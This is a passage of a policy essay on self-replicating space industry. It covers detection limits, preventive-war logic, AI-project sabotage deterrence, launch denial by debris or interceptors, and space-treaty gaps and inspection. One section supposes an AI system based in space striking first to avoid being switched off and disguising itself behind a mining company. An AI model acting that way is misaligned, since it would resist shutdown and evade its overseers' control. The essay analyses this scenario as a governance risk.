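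The factory in NASA's 1980 study uses 1.7 MW, so the telescope could detect its heat only within about 25 to 40 million km. The factory would have to double four or five times to be detectable from as far away as the Sun. The telescope points no more than 120° away from the Sun, so it can observe the part of the belt at Ceres's distance only from about 320 million km or farther. A factory there would have to double six or seven times to be detectable. If the owner also disguised the launch, the factory could grow about a hundredfold there before the telescope detected its heat.

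Detecting the heat is also easier than recognising its source. An asteroid 140 m across absorbs about 20 MW of sunlight and gives it off as heat, so one with a young factory on its surface would look only slightly unusual. Astronomers have found perhaps 40% of the near-Earth asteroids of that size or larger, and Mainzer and colleagues expect the telescope to discover 200,000 to 300,000 new near-Earth objects of all sizes. A rival would have to pick out the asteroid that kept getting brighter, or follow the spacecraft that visited it.

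The far side of the Sun is a better hiding place. The telescope cannot look within 45° of the Sun, which hides the far half of the Earth's orbit. An asteroid that took 13 months to orbit the Sun could stay in this hidden region for about six and a half years before drifting into view. But a second telescope elsewhere in the solar system would remove the blind spot. NASA has shown that this is possible with its two STEREO probes, which together could see the whole surface of the Sun in 2011. Sites well inside the Earth's orbit are easier to detect. Masiero, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *The Sensitivity of NEO Surveyor to Low-Perihelion Asteroids*, expect the telescope to find over 90% of the asteroids wider than about 300 m whose orbits take them close to the Sun.

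A flat collector in the main belt kept edge-on to the Earth can catch at most about 36% of the sunlight it would get by facing the Sun, because the Earth and the Sun are always in nearly the same direction from there. It would also be edge-on to only one observer. A square kilometre of collectors facing the Sun at the Earth's distance from the Sun absorbs more than a gigawatt, enough for the new telescope to detect easily if the collectors were in its field of view.

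Stone's 20% is therefore reasonable for a small factory in the belt or behind the Sun, but much too high for one on the Moon. The owner has a better chance of hiding the factory's purpose than its existence. In low orbit, where tracking is best, companies watched five Chinese satellites fly within a kilometre of one another, two of them metres apart, according to Kari Bingen of CSIS. An American general called it dogfighting. Bingen's colleague Clayton Swope said that many such manoeuvres might be weapons tests, intelligence work or trials of new technology, and that outsiders often cannot tell which. It would be just as hard to tell why a mining company was building more machines every year.

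### Why a rival might attack early

Even a rival that understood the danger would have to decide to fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argues that because war is costly, both sides would normally do better to agree on roughly what a war would give them. This can fail when one side is growing stronger, because nothing will make that side keep a promise to be generous once it no longer fears its rival. This commitment problem can lead the weakening side to fight a preventive war while it still has a good chance of winning. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that the danger comes from shifts in power that are both large and fast.

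Suppose the factory's owner and a rival are in dispute over things worth 100 points in total. If nobody becomes dominant, the rival can expect 45. If it attacks now, it will end up with 40 after its losses in the war. If it waits and the owner becomes dominant, it will have 5. The owner would happily promise it 45 permanently, but can't bind itself to keep that promise. It can, however, hand things over while the rival is still able to fight. If it can hand over 20 points in that time, peace is worth 25 to the rival, which is less than the 40 it would get by attacking. Slower growth leaves more time to make concessions. If the owner could hand over 40 points, peace would be worth 45 and the rival would have no reason to fight.

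This reasoning assumes the rival is certain that the factory will make its owner dominant. If the rival thinks the chance is only one in ten, and the owner offers no concessions, waiting is worth 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 5 = 41 points, so the rival should leave the factory alone. With these numbers, it should attack only if it puts the chance above one in eight. An owner's best protection in the early years may therefore be that most governments find the scenario far-fetched. Each doubling would weaken that protection, because rivals could see that the machines worked.

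Nuclear weapons also protect the factory. If an attack might lead to nuclear war, it could be worth far less than 40 points to the rival, perhaps less than submission. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall that some Americans proposed attacks on the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes before either country had many weapons. Von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union. The United States attacked neither country. States have been more willing to bomb the nuclear sites of much weaker countries, such as Iraq and Syria. A great power's lunar factory would probably be safer from attack than a small country's or a company's.

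### Threatening sabotage of AI projects

A rival could act before a factory is built by attacking the AI needed to run it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence for this earlier stage, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Any state that tried to dominate others through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage its project, much as a nuclear attacker expects retaliation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes escalation from cyberattacks and tampering with AI models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. The threat alone might persuade governments to avoid provocative projects. Under the proposal, the United States and China would also watch each other's projects, keep in contact during crises, and build data centres far from towns so that an attack would kill few people.

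Critics doubt that either side would know when to act. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor, and questions whether the threats are credible. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* finds that chips and data centres, the main things each side would watch, are a weaker guide than the proposal assumes. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, object that the rules of engagement are far less clear than they were for nuclear weapons. AI may improve gradually inside an existing building, which would be harder to recognise than a missile launch.

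*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI may help a project defend itself against hackers and spies so well that covert sabotage no longer works. A rival could then stop the project only by threatening to fire missiles at it, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. Threats of sabotage are therefore likely whether or not anyone adopts the proposal, and agreed measures could make them less dangerous. This is a good reason to prepare for sabotage, but it does not show that sabotage would succeed. A state that expected an attack might hide its project or hurry to finish it.

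Deterrence of this kind may work better against a lunar factory than against a data centre. Rivals can count the factory's buildings from orbit, nobody lives nearby, and a factory that doubles yearly would take years to become dangerous. Rivals could agree to tolerate it up to a certain size and threaten to destroy anything beyond that. The arrangement would weaken if the machines spread to asteroids, where rivals could not count them reliably or reach them quickly.

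### Owners with little to lose on the Earth

Rivals can deter a government by threatening its territory as well as its factory. A company has fewer assets to threaten, but an attack on its factory would probably involve its home government, because under space law the state that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it.

A breakaway colony on the Moon or Mars might have no territory on Earth that rivals could threaten, but if people lived there, they would need air, food, medicines and spare parts, and rivals could cut off any of these that still came from Earth. A blockade would take time to work, and a colony that expected one would build up stocks first. Governments would also find it harder to justify destroying a settlement than an uncrewed factory.

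An AI system whose hardware was all in space could work without any of those supplies once it could make its own chips. Unless it valued something on Earth, rivals would be left with denial, which means making the build-up fail. They would have to act while the system still depended on imports, because they could not count on later threats to restrain it. The commitment problem works in both directions. The system would also have a reason to strike first, because humans might promise to leave it alone and later switch it off.

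In some respects an AI system is easier to attack than a state. It has no country to retaliate for it, and destroying its factory would not humiliate a government. Every state that feared losing control could join the attack, including the one whose rockets had carried the seed. But the attackers would need to know who owned the factory. A system that worked through an ordinary mining company would look like that company, and a foreign attack on it would seem to be an attack on the company's home country.

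### Closing the way into space with debris

An owner might also use force to keep rivals on the Earth. In Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), Fin Moorhouse examines whether someone could leave first and then fill low orbits with so much debris that nobody could follow. His formula for the expected number of destructive collisions during a launch is

E = n × σ × v × t

Here n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ is the area the rocket presents to them, v is their speed relative to the rocket, and t is the time the rocket spends among them. The chance that it gets through is e^(−E).

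From how rarely debris disables satellites, Moorhouse estimates that n × v is now about 10⁻¹¹ destructive fragments per square metre per second. A rocket with an area of 100 square metres that takes 500 seconds to pass through low orbits therefore has

E = 10⁻¹¹ × 100 × 500 = 5 × 10⁻⁷

The risk is one lost rocket in two million launches. It is so small because a rocket crosses the dangerous region in minutes, whereas a satellite stays there for years.

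Debris could increase greatly by accident through Kessler syndrome, a runaway process in which collisions create fragments that cause further collisions. Moorhouse thinks this would probably happen within ten years of an industrial explosion if operators kept breaking traffic and disposal rules and nobody improved ways to avoid or remove debris. His wild guess for the chance of an uncontrolled runaway by the end of the century is 25%. A runaway would be disastrous for satellites in low orbits, but rockets could still leave. Even if the risk rose 500,000-fold, E would be 0.25 and about 78% of launches would succeed, so governments would need roughly 28% more launches to deliver the same number of spacecraft. The smallest fragments would also fall back fairly quickly, because thin air slows them most.

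Deliberate debris could be worse, since its owner could choose the most harmful kind. Moorhouse calculates that 5.8 × 10⁸ kg would cause 100 expected collisions per launch, but converts this to 58,000 tonnes instead of 580,000. His figure for ten collisions is also ten times too low. A second error makes the tonnages five times too high. He multiplies the density of fragments by the rocket's own path of 1,000 km, but fragments moving at 10 km/s relative to the rocket would travel 5,000 km relative to it in 500 seconds. Correcting both errors doubles his figures.

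| Expected collisions per launch | Chance that an unshielded rocket gets through | Moorhouse's figure | With the tonnes corrected | With both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | about 6,000 tonnes | 58,000 tonnes | about 12,000 tonnes |
| 100 | less than 1 in 10⁴³ | about 60,000 tonnes | 580,000 tonnes | about 120,000 tonnes |

The world's rockets put about 2,000 tonnes of payload into orbit in 2024, so launching 12,000 tonnes at that rate would take six years. These are also worst-case figures, in which every fragment is the most damaging size and every hit destroys the rocket. Moorhouse expects the real amounts to be 10 to 1,000 times larger, and drag would force the owner to keep adding more.

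Moorhouse has three main reasons to doubt that the plan would work, and the strongest is shielding. A thin outer sheet breaks up a fast fragment, and the pieces spread out before they reach the main wall, so that wall can be much thinner than a solid plate that stops the whole fragment. The International Space Station uses such shields. For a fragment 1 cm wide, Moorhouse calculates a main wall of 0.66 cm of aluminium. Including the term for the fragment's mass, which he leaves out, raises the figure to about 0.83 cm, but rocket tanks already have walls of around 0.5 cm. The extra weight would reduce the payload. It would be mostly on the upper stage, because the lower stage usually drops away before it reaches the debris.

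If a rocket faces 100 expected collisions with fragments, launching more rockets is hopeless. But a shield that stops 99% of the fragments reduces the expected collisions to 1 and lets 37% of launches through, and a shield that stops 99.9% lets 90% through. Moorhouse is less sure that shields would work against fragments designed to defeat them.

The other two reasons are visibility and retaliation. Nobody could put thousands of tonnes of debris into orbit quickly and in secret, and the launch sites would be easy to attack. Before the debris blocked the way, rivals could launch spacecraft that would only need to delay the leader, not found an industry. The debris would also destroy satellites belonging to nearly every country, including the leader's, and give the victims a reason to unite. A leader based mainly on Earth would be exposed to attack from all of them, and if it could defeat them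 all, it would hardly need the debris.

An owner on the Moon would be harder to punish, and a lunar industry that made a million tonnes a year would have plenty of material. But anything that falls from the Moon reaches Earth too fast to stay in a low orbit unless something slows it down. Moorhouse thinks slowing it down would take either months, giving rivals time to respond, or a large fleet of powered vehicles, which would remove most of the advantage of starting from the Moon.

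He does not examine other ways to stop launches. An owner with many interceptors could do it better than with debris, and could let its own rockets through. A rocket takes eight or nine minutes to reach orbit, roughly twice as long as a long-range missile burns, and it cannot hide or turn far from its path. If the American Physical Society's geometry for missile defence is scaled up, about 150 interceptors in low orbits could keep one in range of a rocket launched anywhere on the Earth, compared with about 2,300 for a solid-fuelled missile. If each interceptor and the satellite that houses it weighed 600 kg together, a 5,000-tonne fleet could cover about 55 rockets launched together. An industry that started at 100 tonnes and doubled every year would reach 5,000 tonnes between five and six years after landing, and could then build such a fleet in about a year. Rivals could still shoot at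 the fleet from the ground, but they would have much less time to reach the factory than the decades it needs to outgrow the Earth.

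## Preventing it by law and inspection

Governments could also try to prevent a dangerous build-up by agreement, before anyone has to decide whether to attack a factory. The main law is the United Nations' Outer Space Treaty of 1967, to which the United States, Russia and China are all parties. It has no rules on machines that copy themselves, but several of its articles affect what the owner of such machines may do.

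### What the Outer Space Treaty covers

Under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, no state can acquire the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or in any other way. A state that covered the Moon's best polar ground with factories would therefore gain no title to it. Article I gives every state free access to all areas of celestial bodies, but there is no rule for sharing a site that somebody's machines already fill.

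Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty bans states from stationing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction anywhere in space. It also bans military bases, weapons tests and military manoeuvres on the Moon and other celestial bodies, which states must use "exclusively for peaceful purposes". These extra restrictions do not apply in Earth orbit or open space, so a conventional interceptor there is legal. The Belfer Center's *The New Space Race* notes that the treaty does not mention anti-satellite weapons.

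Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and continually supervise them. Under Article VIII, a state keeps jurisdiction over the objects on its register. It is less clear who has jurisdiction over copies built from asteroid rock, because nobody launched them from the Earth. Article VIII's ownership clause mentions objects "constructed on a celestial body", but the 1975 Registration Convention only requires states to register objects they launch.

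Article IX requires a state to consult other states before doing anything it has reason to think would harmfully interfere with their activities. Other states can also ask for consultation, but they cannot veto the activity.

Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty is the closest thing to an inspection regime. Parties must open their installations on celestial bodies to one another's representatives, on a reciprocal basis and after reasonable notice. The visitors need their own transport, and the notice gives the owner time to hide things. An owner might also argue that a state with no installations has nothing to offer in return. The article doesn't cover factories floating in open space. The Arms Control Association's short summary, *Outer Space Treaty*, finds no compliance measures in the treaty. A party can also leave on one year's notice (Article XVI), and in that year a factory that doubled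 every three months would grow 16-fold.

### A mining company that makes interceptors

Suppose a company mines an asteroid under licence from its home state, copies its factories without limit, makes interceptors without nuclear warheads, and parks them in Earth orbit.

| Act | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Landing a licensed factory on the asteroid | Permitted | Free use (I), with state supervision (VI) |
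| Mining the rock and selling it | Disputed | States differ on whether this is appropriation (II) |
| Copying the factory without limit | Permitted, until it shuts others out | No article on replication; free access (I) and consultation (IX) still apply |
| Claiming the asteroid for the home state | Banned | II |
| Making interceptors on the asteroid | Disputed, probably banned | "Peaceful purposes" (IV), but no explicit ban on manufacture |
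| Testing interceptors on the asteroid | Banned | IV |
| Making interceptors in a factory that floats in open space | Permitted | The stricter part of IV covers only celestial bodies |
| Parking conventional interceptors in Earth orbit | Permitted | IV bans only weapons of mass destruction there |
| Destroying another state's satellite | Banned, except in self-defence | The UN Charter, which applies in space (III) |

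The company could therefore avoid the clearest bans by smelting metal on the asteroid and assembling the interceptors in a workshop floating a few hundred metres away. The treaty also does not define a celestial body, so it is unclear which rules would apply once the factories had consumed the whole asteroid.

The home state is the main legal check because it can refuse or withdraw the licence, but this check fails if the state wants the interceptors itself. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours asks in *Space governance* whether countries might compete to offer space companies the lightest rules, as some do for merchant ships. The treaty would not bind an AI system acting for itself. States could hold a government responsible for the system only if they could trace it to a company or spacecraft under that government's supervision.

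### Who owns what a factory digs up

The 1979 Moon Agreement, which also covers asteroids, would have settled ownership in favour of sharing. It calls lunar resources the "common heritage of mankind", and its parties promise to set up an international regime once mining is about to become feasible. The agreement has been in force since 1984, although the Belfer Center mistakenly says it never entered into force. The Philippines and Türkiye told a UN meeting in April 2026 that they belong to it, according to the United Nations' *Outer Space* transcripts. But it has fewer than 20 parties, and Exovera's *China International Space Law* (2025) notes that China, the United States and Russia have stayed out.

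The United States took the opposite course. *Outsourcing the final frontier*, a working paper from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026), explains that a 2015 law lets Americans sell the resources they extract in space. The Artemis Accords, American-led principles for exploring the Moon that 67 countries had signed by mid-2026, affirm that extraction is not in itself national appropriation. Luxembourg, Japan and the United Arab Emirates have passed similar resource laws. China and Russia lead a rival programme, the International Lunar Research Station, but the two camps may be closer on mining than this suggests. SpaceNews interprets a Chinese submission to the UN as accepting the use of space resources within the limits of the 1967 treaty.

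For this scenario, the Accords' safety zones matter more than the right to sell. A safety zone is an area around an operation where others are expected to coordinate with the operator to avoid interfering with its work. The zones must respect free access, and their size should suit the operation. Marcuzzi and Terzi ask who will set their size and whether anyone will guard them. Replication makes these questions more urgent. A thousand factories, about ten doublings from one, would cover about 3,100 square kilometres if each had a separate zone 1 km in radius. Latecomers would then need to coordinate with the owner at almost every site worth visiting, even though no state had claimed any territory.

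A UN working group is trying to agree on principles for space resources. Its chair, Steven Freeland, said in April 2026 that a consolidated draft would be ready by early September and that the group aimed for consensus by 2027, according to a United Nations transcript. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) quotes a line from the draft declaring that extraction is not inherently appropriation. In October 2025 that line was still in brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed on. The group would produce recommendations, which the General Assembly might adopt. The group's mandate, set out in UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, covers mining and the sharing of benefits but does not mention self-replication.

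### Talks on weapons in space

The United States opposes new treaties. Its delegation told the UN's space law subcommittee in April 2026 that "we do not need further legally binding agreements," though it was willing to discuss non-binding principles, according to a UN transcript. President Trump's order on space policy, *Ensuring American Space Superiority* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for prototype missile defences by 2028, the first parts of a permanent lunar outpost by 2030, and the ability to counter threats as far out as the Moon. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary argues that the policy will also need practical safety rules that all countries support.

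China's ambassador told the UN in 2024 that China was committed to negotiating a binding treaty on weapons in space, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Told Certain States Declaring Outer Space ‘a War-Fighting Domain’*. A year later, Shen (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate*, warned that Golden Dome's interceptors made an arms race in space a real threat. Russia also supports a treaty, and in August 2026 its envoy in Geneva again proposed a ban on placing weapons in space and on using force against objects there (TASS's *Russian envoy cautions US, West against triggering arms race in outer space* (2026)).

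Such a ban would close the gap that lets the mining company park its interceptors in orbit. It would be hard to verify, because an interceptor can look much like a tug that moves cargo. China and Russia's 2014 draft left verification to a possible later protocol, and the United States rejected it partly for that reason. Many Western governments have preferred to start with rules on behaviour. In 2023 a UN committee voted 166 to 9 for a working group on norms of behaviour and 122 to 49 for a rival group on a binding treaty, according to the United Nations' *Consensus Scuttled in First Committee over Two Competing Draft Resolutions*. The General Assembly later merged the two groups.

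Limits on the scenario's drones look no closer. In November 2026, states at UN talks on autonomous weapons gave themselves until 2028 to work on a possible accord but did not commit to binding rules (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

### What a workable limit would need

A law limiting self-replicating industry would first have to define it. A ban on factories that make all their own parts would be easy to evade, because an owner could keep importing a few chips and grow almost as fast. A better test is how many tonnes of machinery a site builds for each tonne it imports. A threshold of ten tonnes, for example, would catch any factory that makes more than 90% of its own parts by mass.

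The limit on mass depends on how quickly others can respond. If an industry becomes dangerous at a mass D, its stock doubles in a time T, and rivals need a time R to notice a breach and stop it, the highest safe limit is

D ÷ 2^(R/T)

We set D at 5,000 tonnes, the mass at which a lunar industry could build, within about a year, a fleet able to block many launches from Earth. We use the response times estimated earlier for an attack on the Moon.

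| Doubling time | Limit if a weapon is ready (7 months) | Limit if rivals must first build one (31 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | about 3,300 tonnes | about 830 tonnes |
| 3 months | about 1,000 tonnes | about 4 tonnes |

Even the slower response would allow a useful lunar industry if factories doubled every year, but it would rule out NASA's 100-tonne seed if they doubled every three months. The treaty would therefore have to limit growth rate as well as mass, or its members would have to keep the means of enforcement ready. The limit should also apply to each state's total, so that a company could not escape it by splitting into fifty smaller ones.

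Inspection works best before launch, while the whole seed is still on the Earth and has to pass through one of a few dozen launch sites. States would declare each payload, and inspectors would weigh it and look for machine tools, furnaces and large stocks of chips. If chips make up 0.1% of the machinery's mass and all come from Earth, the number shipped limits how large the industry can be. But a rocket that lifts 100 tonnes could land about 26 tonnes of chips on the Moon, enough for 26,000 tonnes of machinery, so one missed cargo would matter. Tracking chip shipments would also stop working once the owner could make chips in space, so a chip plant off the Earth is a natural thing to ban or to watch most closely. Governments would resist opening spy satellites to foreign inspectors, though scanners that reveal only whether a cargo contains industrial machinery might help.

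On the Moon, inspectors could build on the right to visit under Article XII. A visit to the asteroid belt takes about 15 months, and a factory that doubled every three months would grow 32-fold in that time. Cameras and power meters would therefore have to stay there permanently and send their readings by radio. States would also need to pool their tracking data, since telescopes can miss a small factory in the belt or behind the Sun. Some voluntary information sharing has begun, though it would not expose an owner that lied. The United States has been reporting its lunar missions to the UN under Article XI, and the Open Lunar Foundation's *2026, LSC, CRP, Lunar Policy Platform UNCOPUOS* (2026) describes a shared record of lunar missions called the Lunar Ledger.

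Members would also have to agree in advance on how to respond to a breach. They could start by stopping chip shipments and refusing launches, then jam the factory's radio links, and destroy it only if those steps failed. Leaving the decision to the UN Security Council would probably not work, because the states most likely to own such a factory can veto its resolutions.

### Where the comparison with nuclear safeguards fails

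The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. It faces a problem similar to that of inspecting space factories, since peaceful and military nuclear programmes use much of the same equipment. Its inspectors count material, seal containers and install cameras. They aim to detect the loss of 8 kg of separated plutonium, roughly what a first bomb might take, within a month.

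The agency can do this because plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce and hard to make. A self-replicating factory runs on rock and sunlight, which nobody can ration, so its imported chips are the nearest equivalent to a scarce material that inspectors could track. Missing a factory would also be worse than missing eight kilograms of plutonium, because the plutonium doesn't grow, while a factory that doubled every year would be a thousand times larger after ten years.

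The International Atomic Energy Agency mainly inspects states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers, which include the states most likely to own a lunar factory, accept its inspections only at sites they choose. New START is a closer model. It allowed the United States and Russia each to make up to 18 inspections a year of the other's nuclear forces, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty expired in February 2026.

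Even working safeguards mostly just delay violations. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb less than four years later. A factory that doubled in size every year would have grown more than tenfold in that time.

### When the government depends on the company

Since Article VI leaves the supervision of companies to their home states, any limit would depend on whether those states could refuse their companies permission. Marcuzzi and Terzi doubt that they could. By their figures, SpaceX's share of all mass launched into orbit rose from under 10% in 2014 to nearly 80% in 2025, and its share of the mass on American launches reached 94%. Starlink satellites account for 72% of SpaceX's launches, so the company creates much of the demand that keeps its rockets busy and cheap. When President Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's government contracts in 2025, chief executive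 Elon Musk threatened to retire the capsule that carries American astronauts to the International Space Station.

Marcuzzi and Terzi compare this with the East India Companies. England's charter of 1600 and later grants let the English company make treaties, govern territory and wage war where no European government had real control. The state came to rely on the company's loans and feared losing ground to the Dutch, so it put off reform. In 1693 Parliament found that the company had been bribing MPs, but they voted against a takeover by the Crown. Nearly a quarter of them held company stock. The government appointed a governor-general in 1773, ended the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813, and took over its territories only in 1858.

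The comparison is useful for understanding dependence but weaker for understanding control. Marcuzzi and Terzi concede that space has no inhabitants to conquer or tax. Britain could also take over the company because its directors, shareholders and charter were all in London. A space company's managers are just as easy to reach, but controlling them would matter less once its machines no longer needed launches or chips from Earth.

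Marcuzzi and Terzi think governments will not weaken their own champions during a race, so they suggest ways to depend on them less:

- attach conditions to government contracts
- pay to keep a second launch company in business
- put a public representative on the board
- buy a small stake
- coordinate purchases with other Artemis countries

These measures would help a government keep its options open, but none of them limits how large a company's factories can grow. One part of such a limit would be easier to enforce while a single company launches nearly four-fifths of the world's payload mass, because one regulator with access to its cargo lists could check most of what leaves the Earth. But that regulator would be American, so China would have to trust it or send its own inspectors.

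### Rules now or later

At the April 2026 meeting, Indonesia asked for agreements on sharing benefits before exploration begins, and Greece suggested learning from the bodies that govern the deep seabed and Antarctica. 80,000 Hours argues that arms control may be easiest before anyone has built or tested a weapon. It adds that the first self-replicating probes could determine who controls distant places for a very long time. The 1967 treaty gives some support for acting early, since it banned military bases on the Moon two years before anyone landed there, and nobody has built one.

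That success may have been easy, because nobody had much use for a lunar base. Marcuzzi and Terzi argue similarly that cooperation in Antarctica has lasted partly because mining there has never been profitable. They still favour early rules in space, because companies will set precedents that become harder to reverse. 80,000 Hours notes that full shared ownership would leave little reason to go to space at all, because an owner would have to give away everything it gained.

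Others expect early rules to fail or do harm. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that later decisions could override today's agreements, especially if advanced AI changes who holds power, and that rules written now might lock in worse ideas than people would have later. A government in a race also worries that it would obey the limit while its rival cheated. Inspection could ease that fear only if it caught cheating within the time the factories take to double once or twice.

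States could declare payloads and share tracking data without knowing the factories' doubling time or the smallest seed that works. Doing so would also help prevent collisions and disputes over sites. A strict cap would be guesswork today because it depends on those two numbers, which nobody knows. The case for leaving the matter alone is that no one has yet mined a saleable tonne of anything in space. 80,000 Hours rates space governance below its top priorities, partly because AI may arrive first and matter more.

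States could also agree now on a limit that would take effect only when a factory first built more than ten tonnes of machinery for each tonne it imported. They would give up almost nothing until then, and none of them could be sure whose factory it would restrict. If they waited until a factory reached that point, they would have to negotiate with an owner that already knew it was ahead.
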